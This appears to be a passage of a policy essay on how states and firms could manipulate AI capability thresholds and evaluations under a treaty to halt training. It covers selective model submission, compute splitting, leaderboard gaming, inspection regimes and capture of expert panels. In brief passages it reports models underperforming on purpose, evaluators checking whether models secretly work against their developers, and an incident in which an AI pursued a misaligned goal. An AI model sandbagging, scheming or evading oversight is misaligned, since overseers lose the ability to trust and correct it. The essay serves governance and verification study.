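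Public debate soon mixed up results from the two harnesses. OpenAI used the 99.9 percent figure when it launched Astra, and according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison implied that Astra did nearly thirteen times as well as Sol, but on the Standard harness it did about eight times as well. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

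Companies have influenced thresholds more directly by writing them. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that most of the specific proposals had come from the companies' own policies, with little explanation of how they had chosen the levels. He doesn't blame them, since thorough research could have taken years. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A treaty that adopted these thresholds because they were already available would start from definitions that a few American companies wrote for their own products.

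### Two models that change places

Two states could each propose a reasonable definition of the threshold that covers only the other's programme, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the length of task the model completes half the time and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

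Suppose State A's model has a 50 percent chance of success on 40-hour tasks (h = 40), and State B's has the same chance on 24-hour tasks (h = 24). State A's model is less consistent, with k = 2/3 compared with k = 2 for State B's. The chance of success is 80 percent where (t/h)^k equals 1/4, which happens at 5-hour tasks for State A's model and 12-hour tasks for State B's. Suppose also that each developer's own software raises the 50 percent figure, to 44 hours for State A's model and 60 hours for State B's.

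| The threshold is met if the model completes | State A's model | State B's model | Which crosses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-hour tasks half the time, with common software | 40 hours | 24 hours | Only State A's |
| 8-hour tasks four times in five, with common software | 5 hours | 12 hours | Only State B's |
| 32-hour tasks half the time, with the developer's software | 44 hours | 60 hours | Both, with State B's ahead |

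State B can defend the first definition by saying that an attacker who fails can try again, so a model that succeeds half the time is dangerous enough. State A can defend the second by saying that a failed attack exposes the attacker, so the threshold should depend on whether the model is reliable. Anyone might defend the third by pointing out that real attackers will use the best software they can get. Nobody would need to lie to make these arguments, and each would be correct for some kinds of attack.

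### How the naval powers defined a ton

At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers by weight. They then had to agree how to measure that weight. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a hobby historian's account, says the obvious method was to weigh each ship with some fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board. The Americans objected because their ships needed a great deal of fuel to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean.

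Suppose an American cruiser carries 3,000 tons of fuel and an Italian cruiser carries 1,000. If a 10,000-ton limit includes fuel, the American ship has 7,000 tons left for its hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian ship has 9,000. If the limit excludes fuel, both have 10,000, though the American ship still has to use some of that on room for its fuel.

The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship ever put to sea in that condition. This definition could greatly reduce a ship's tonnage on paper. One 1922 design in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* displaces 38,830 tons by the normal measure and 33,000 by the treaty's, which is 15 percent less.

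Other limits also followed the ships countries already had. The ceiling for cruisers, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, came from a British class. Japan kept a battleship that was on the list for scrapping, because it had entered service a few weeks earlier and schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. In return, the Americans finished two more of their own and Britain got to build two new ones. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, held Britain's new ships to 35,000 tons, although the British argued that they needed larger ones to make up for their older, inferior vessels. The naval history site Navy General Board interprets this as an American effort to define parity between the two navies, made easier because Hughes knew Britain couldn't afford another naval race.

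Countries kept arguing over the definition after signing it. When the Americans converted two battlecruisers into carriers, they couldn't make the ships work within the 33,000-ton limit. They claimed an extra 3,000 tons under a clause that let countries protect existing ships against air and submarine attack, but still listed the ships at 33,000. According to Hansard (1931), the official record of the British Parliament, a member who asked whether all the navies counted ammunition in the same way was told that this was not known.

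Even so, Naval Gazing judges that the treaty stopped the arms race and cut spending, despite extensive Japanese cheating. Every country in the negotiations knew exactly which ships it had, so countries can reach a workable agreement even when they know who would gain from it. It helped that the negotiators could trade one ship for another. Such trades are harder for a capability threshold, because the parties would be negotiating over models that don't exist yet.

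The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. During the talks, the nuclear powers favoured different exceptions for very small explosions, with proposed limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to a hundred tons or more, but they eventually dropped them all. The United States takes the ban to mean zero yield, which rules out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to that standard, which Russia denied. A zero-yield limit favours no country's weapons programme on paper, but outsiders can hardly tell who is complying at such small yields.

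### Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit

One remedy is to settle the definition before the parties know how it will affect them. In the example above, State A would have no reason to prefer 80 percent reliability to 50 percent if it didn't yet know that its model would be erratic. The same goes for cheating, since few people could have predicted years in advance whose models would cheat most.

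It works much less well for scope, because governments already know whether they have secret military programmes and whether their companies publish their models. The only neutral choice may be to include everything, which would require inspecting the programmes that states most want to hide.

A threshold agreed early also goes out of date quickly. On the same Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent with Sol to 62.7 percent with Astra, so by September the leading model could exceed a pass mark that looked remote in July. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want to revise even training-compute thresholds, which are simpler, every couple of months, while another proposal has states meeting at least once a year. Each revision reopens the bargaining, at a point when everyone's position is known. Applying revised rules only to models whose training hasn't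 begun would reduce the temptation to push for a favourable threshold, but models already in training would still be judged by the old test, even if it had a known flaw.

An agreed rule can also produce a clear result that the assessor doesn't believe. METR's rule for cheating predated the Sol evaluation and produced a figure of 11.3 hours, but METR wouldn't endorse it. Whether the parties should follow a fixed protocol anyway depends partly on how much they distrust case-by-case judgement.

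Karnofsky's "limit evals" could define a threshold without fixing every detail. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as a full laboratory trial with amateurs and a harmless organism. If the parties agreed on the limit eval, assessors could keep designing cheaper tests, provided they could argue that a model that failed a cheaper test would also fail the limit eval. Passing the limit eval wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous, but Karnofsky would act as if there were a strong chance that it is. A government facing a halt might refuse to accept this unless it had agreed to it beforehand.

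### Using several tests

The other remedy is to require more than one test, so that no single choice of test decides the finding. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose each test reports a crossing 10 percent of the time when there is none and misses a real crossing 20 percent of the time, and the tests err independently.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed crossings |
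|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

If a halt requires a model to cross the threshold on all three tests, a state can prevent one by distorting a single test. If crossing on any one test is enough, a single badly chosen test can force a halt on everybody. Requiring two out of three is better than relying on a single test in both respects, because a state would have to distort two tests to change the result. In the example of the two models, each crosses the threshold under two of the three definitions, so all three rules would treat State A and State B alike. With other numbers they might not, but each state would find it harder to catch only its rival.

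Assuming that the tests are independent is optimistic. Astra's six runs with the Standard harness all fell below 80 percent, so three tests that used that harness and differed only in reasoning effort would have given the same wrong result. A useful set of tests has to vary whatever is in dispute, including the harness and the treatment of cheating.

Tests like ARC-AGI-3 are relatively cheap, at roughly $17,000 to $50,000 a run. Trials with human volunteers would cost far more and take longer, and meanwhile a model that might be dangerous is put on hold or continues training. The parties also have more to negotiate, because they must agree on each test and, before any results arrive, on the rule for combining them. Otherwise they will have the same problem the public had with Astra, when two scores were published and each side could quote the one it preferred.

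## How can states and firms steer which models are tested?

Even with fair tests, assessors learn nothing about a model they never see. In most testing today, the developer decides which model to hand over, when, and how much access to give. If a finding could halt training, the developer would have reason to use each of these choices to protect its strongest model, and its government might help.

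### Ways to keep the strongest model out of the test

The simplest method is to leave a training run off the declaration. This is easiest for military projects, where few people know about the run and secrecy is expected. But anyone who discovered the omission would recognize it as a breach, so a cautious government might prefer methods it could defend in public.

A developer could submit a weaker version of its model for testing. Training produces many saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, and developers often make several versions from one checkpoint through further training. OpenAI said in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4. This practice gives testers more time and isn't suspicious.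 Under a halt agreement, though, a developer could hand over only the early checkpoint and say, perhaps truthfully, that the schedule left no time to test the finished model.

If the rules cover only training runs above a compute limit, a developer can avoid them by splitting the training into smaller runs. Suppose the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a company wants to use 4 × 10²⁵. It trains a model with half of that, and a subsidiary later continues the training with the other half. Neither run reaches the limit, but the final model has been trained with the full 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sensible rule would count all the compute used to train a model, including any used to train earlier models it builds on.

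A company can also avoid pre-release testing by keeping a model for its own use. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. They did so voluntarily, however, and none stood to lose its training programme because of the result.

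States and firms can also manipulate when models are tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is reasonable when everyone wants an informative test, but it lets the developer set the schedule. In the earlier hypothetical, the length of task that State A's models can manage doubles every four months. If State A submits a model every six months, one model could manage 31-hour tasks, just under the 32-hour threshold, and the next nearly 88-hour tasks. State A would then be training past the threshold for most of the time between the two tests without a finding against it.

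Finally, a developer can submit the right model but restrict what the assessor does with it, by allowing only a few days of testing, providing poor tools or forbidding further training. Weak elicitation of this kind caused the four-month delay in the same hypothetical. Developers have real secrets and security concerns, so an assessor can't treat every restriction as obstruction. Models can also underperform on purpose, with or without their developer's knowledge, so a low score alone is never conclusive.

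### How much a developer gains by choosing

A developer that can choose which version of a model to submit has a large advantage even if every test is honest. Suppose it has five versions, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of scoring below the threshold and passing as safe. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the developer has about a 97 percent chance of having at least one version that passes.

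If each of n versions has a chance q of scoring below the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Versions to choose from | Each has a 50% chance of scoring below | Each has a 10% chance of scoring below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 27 | Almost 100% | 94% |

These figures are too high for most real cases, because versions of the same model share most of their abilities. If there is a 50 percent chance that all five versions give the same result, and they otherwise vary independently, the developer's chance of having a version that passes falls from 97 to 73 percent. If all five always gave the same result, the chance would be 50 percent, and choosing among them would not help the developer.

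Scores can vary between versions of a model for two reasons. One version may be weaker than the others, in which case its low score is accurate but is little evidence of what the others can do. Or it may be just as capable and have scored low by chance. A developer can exploit chance even with a single model, by testing it several times and reporting the lowest score, provided the developer sees the scores before deciding which one counts.

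### The Leaderboard Illusion

Something similar happened on a public leaderboard, although the developers there wanted high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

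The researchers combined data on two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

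Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of these private versions, so they ran an experiment to measure how much a developer could gain by choosing among them. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error, so a developer that could discard the lower score would have gained places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated testing more versions, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

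Private testing also gave developers more of the site's questions to learn from. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. If an assessor let developers practise on its tests, its scores would also depend partly on how well the developers knew the tests.

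The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and questionable analysis. They said that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. Leaving out those scores is reasonable in a ranking meant to help people choose a chatbot, but it would be a poor rule for a halt, because the unreleased model may be the dangerous one. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The paper shows that Meta and others could pick their best scores, and how much this could help, but not how much any particular company gained.

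A developer can also have one version of a model tested and release another. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. But it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd.

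Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The equivalent for a halt would be to count every version the assessor tests and base the decision on the highest score. Developers could then no longer discard results, but they could still run the same tests themselves and submit only a version they knew would score low. To prevent this, the assessor would have to keep some of its test questions secret, and governments may be reluctant to accept a halt based on questions they have never seen.

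### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned the risk of checking only what a state declares. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that none of it goes into weapons. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on the material and activities states had declared.

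Iraq was a party to the treaty and accepted these inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found an extensive secret weapons programme that the annual visits had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch, 2004). Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that people mainly blamed the limits of the inspection system, although the IAEA could have used its existing powers better.

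After about five years of review and negotiation, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Inspectors had previously concentrated on whether a state had diverted declared material. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains that they now also needed to be able to detect material and activities that a state had never declared. The protocol gave them three kinds of help:

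- More information. States describe much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, and include research that uses no nuclear material.
- More access. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can ask to visit places the state has not declared.
- Environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces and collect soil or water to look for tiny traces of uranium and plutonium.

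Sampling had already proved useful in North Korea. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors could therefore conclude, without finding the missing plutonium, that the declaration was false and that North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

States can decline to join the protocol, and by October 2017 it was in force in 129 of the 148 countries that had signed it. Iran, whose programme caused the most concern, stopped applying it in February 2021. The reform also took six years from the discovery in Iraq, where defeat in war had forced the government to let inspectors in. AI negotiators could hardly count on learning about a hidden training run that way.

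They could still copy the idea of collecting information about everything around the declared activity, so that a false declaration conflicts with other evidence. For AI, this would mean collecting information about chips, data centres, electricity and staff as well as models.

### A register of training runs, checked against chips and power

A register would require developers to record each large training run before it starts, with the planned compute, the location and any earlier model it builds on. Developers could also file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that is calculated from the model's internal numbers and changes if any of them change. The assessor could then confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer uses, without keeping a copy. Comparing fingerprints would have caught a substitution like Meta's, but it can't reveal a model that a developer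 never registers.

Inspectors could look for unregistered runs by comparing the register with the amount of computing each party's chips could do. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. In 90 days they could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer can account for only 90 percent of this, the remaining tenth is 3.1 × 10²⁵, enough for a training run above the 2.5 × 10²⁵ limit. Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost all of the computing, even though honest developers also lose time to repairs, failed experiments and idle chips.

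Electricity records would help inspectors find large undeclared data centres and estimate the most computation a declared one could have done. But inspectors can't easily tell from these records whether a data centre was training a model or answering customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later repeat short stretches of the declared training to see whether it produced those snapshots. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, though, and neither the US nor China would readily show them the chips in its military data centres.

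### Letting the assessor choose

The assessor can remove the developer's advantage in the five-version example by choosing which versions to test. If it picks one at random, the chance of a score below the threshold returns to 50 percent. If it picks two at random and counts the higher score, the chance falls to 25 percent. If it tests all five and counts the highest score, the chance falls to 3 percent.

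But testing more versions raises the chance of halting training by mistake. Suppose none of the five has the dangerous ability and each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. Testing one version gives a 10 percent chance of a mistaken halt, while testing all five and counting the highest score gives a 41 percent chance. Retesting any version that crosses the threshold would reduce this risk, as long as the parties agree on the procedure beforehand and the developer can't keep asking for more retests.

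Purely random selection is also wasteful, since most checkpoints come from early in training and are weaker than the final model. The assessor would do better to always test the latest version and the one the company's own staff use most, plus a few others chosen at random. A company can hide a model it rarely uses, but using a weak model for its own work just to mislead the assessor would hold that work back. Unannounced test dates would make it harder for the company to arrange for tests to fall between improvements.

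### Whistleblowers

People who work on a hidden project may be the best source of information about it. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, and IAEA inspectors visited Natanz the following February. A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could reveal a hidden one if they had someone to tell and protection afterwards.

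A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to provide that protection. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but fewer employees will talk to evaluators if they think they could be fired for it.

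An international agreement could require each party to let employees contact the assessor confidentially and to forbid retaliation. These protections would work best for commercial laboratories in countries with independent courts. An engineer working on a secret military model in the United States or China could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. A rival government could also send false reports through this channel, so the assessor should treat a tip as a reason to inspect rather than as proof.

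### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators were to have access like an employee's. That access would let them look for models and results the company hasn't mentioned, whereas an ordinary outside reviewer mostly judges what the company sends. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, for example, METR used unpublished documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic provided.

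On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's first arrangement. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

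OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. The details are much narrower than Altman's promise, and many of them appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
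|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one selected run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with agreed claims, models and periods |
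| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI offer useful protection against hiding an unfavourable result about a model on the agreed list, but they do little to reveal selective declaration, where a model is left off that list. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo can also tell readers when a redaction weakens its conclusions.

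METR's six employees at Anthropic are better placed to notice such a model, because they can see internal systems beyond a single project. Whether they would notice it depends on how much Anthropic's own risk teams can see. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected run. Choosing the largest run was sensible because it may well carry the most risk, but it doesn't give METR a way to check what else the company is training. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step, because nobody forced OpenAI to make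 them.

Evaluators also need enough time and people to use their access. Three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A company could therefore appear completely open while giving a small team more records than it can read.

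Evaluators have published conclusions unwelcome to the companies they assessed. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development, and criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its wording. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. However, both companies chose their evaluators, and none of these findings could have stopped a company's training.

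A treaty between states would need much more, because neither arrangement lets China check an American company or the United States check a Chinese one. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what even friendly American evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies would have much stronger reasons to refuse access to a team that included Chinese government experts, and Chinese companies would have the same reasons to refuse Americans.

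## How can an expert panel be captured, and what protects its independence?

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. A halt agreement would need an assessor that both sides trusted more than evaluators chosen this way, and an international panel of experts is an obvious candidate. But states and firms can also capture a panel, so that it serves the interests of those it assesses or of one of its sponsors. This can happen without bribery, and the experts may sincerely think they are neutral.

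### Routes to capture

Capture can begin with the choice of experts. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating gave higher marks to athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, where the international federation picked the judges, the other judges offset this bias by marking those athletes slightly lower. In figure skating, where national federations picked the judges, the other judges' marks reinforced the bias, which suggests they were trading votes.

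Who pays auditors may also affect what they report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 inspections of factories for labour violations. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the same person had inspected the factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that payment caused the difference.

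A government can also lend staff to the assessor while continuing to pay them, an arrangement called secondment. The UN commission that began inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 relied heavily on such staff. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's leadership. The UN later replaced the commission with one that put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

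Future employers can also influence experts' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a job doesn't always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI evaluators would have incentives both to favor developers and to show their skill through strict assessments, because the developers they assess are also among the main employers of people with their training.

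Companies control much of what an assessor can learn. According to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but a company can still influence the evidence behind an assessor's conclusions even if it has no power over the conclusions themselves. An assessor that will need the company's cooperation again next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

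The last two routes are less visible. A panel's secretariat, its permanent staff, may decide which papers the experts read and who writes the first draft. If governments have to approve the final text, they can change it after the experts have finished.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The nearest thing to a global assessor is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel cannot order a halt. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it doesn't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and it covers only non-military AI. It synthesizes existing research in an annual report, and in shorter briefs when it sees a need, so it isn't set up to test models. The European Union's scientific panel has slightly more formal power. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*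 (2026), it can alert the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, to a systemic risk.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 places. AP reports that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 candidates, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

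The United States objected to the panel itself. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach", complained that the selection was "non-transparent" and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two of the 40 members are American professors, but neither represents the US government. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject him without withholding its support from the other 39. Separate votes would have solved that problem, but if each state could veto any name, a hostile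 state could block every appointment.

Governments disagreed during the negotiations about how independent of them the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the disagreement in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted some say over the panel's administration and more involvement in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping out the influence of large technology companies, he writes, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

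Four members can't carry a vote of 40 alone, but they could decide a close one. If the other 36 split evenly, the side the four joined would win 22 to 18. The panel may not vote at all, though. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so the founding resolution doesn't say how the panel should set its procedures. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then administer them. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the result.

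The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, didn't settle this. It presents a broad consensus and notes that "no member endorses every point". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel doesn't say who disagreed about what, or how many members had to agree before it included a statement. They also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models while relying heavily on evidence from developers.

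Member states had also resisted giving the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from the two other bodies that reviewed the applicants. The UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. That protects the findings from editing, but it doesn't stop the secretariat from influencing which questions the panel takes up.

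The panel's funding was unsettled from the start. The founding resolution asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to support the panel within existing resources. When a journalist pointed out that there were none, Guterres replied that he was sure of "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to a UN transcript. The panel's preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders. Tucker and colleagues describe the Omidyar fund as rooted in technology wealth. The report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the funding. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but the report doesn't include their declarations.

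On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the panel assessed. Such ties are a reason for closer scrutiny, but they don't show that a donor changed any of the panel's conclusions.

Four days earlier, the panel had published a brief that was harsh on OpenAI, with none of the leniency a donor might have hoped for. The brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that the Hugging Face incident had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bias could also affect what a panel chooses to study. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some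 prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity.

Oweke notes that briefs like this one get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports. The panel therefore published its first assessment of an incident at a named company under its weaker procedure, as an advance unedited version. A finding that could halt training would be just as urgent, and the company it hurt would attack any gap in the review.

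### Government approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors attend and can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. This makes it hard for governments to insert something false, though they can more easily take something out.

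In Berlin in April 2014, governments edited the summary of a report on cutting emissions. They removed charts that grouped countries by income and showed how quickly emissions had grown in upper-middle-income countries. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that they had also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He thought the government representatives had a conflict of interest, because they were editing a scientific text about negotiations they took part in. The full chapter stayed as the scientists had written it, so anyone could see what the summary left out.

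The main argument for the procedure is that governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. But the procedure is slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would double at least 18 times in one cycle.

The safer arrangement for a halt would let the assessor issue its finding without government approval and leave states to decide only how to respond. When governments shorten the summary of an IPCC report, the scientists can still point to the intact chapter behind it. But a finding that a model has crossed the threshold may be only one sentence long, and if governments can edit that sentence, the supporting evidence offers little protection.

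### Changed data at the World Bank

Scientists in the room can at least see the edits governments make. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, show what can happen inside the organisation that hosts the assessors. After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the Bank suspended the reports and later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm published its findings in September 2021.

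A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and the Bank's leaders were trying to raise capital from member countries, including China, which was expected to play an important part. WilmerHale found that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president pressured the team to improve China's ranking. Staff first tested broader changes, such as including data from Hong Kong, then changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. The published report ranked China 78th.

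The investigators also found improper changes to data on Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. They noted that the Bank had a conflict of interest, because it ranked governments while selling them advice on how to improve their scores. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her, saying the evidence didn't conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The Bank ended the reports.

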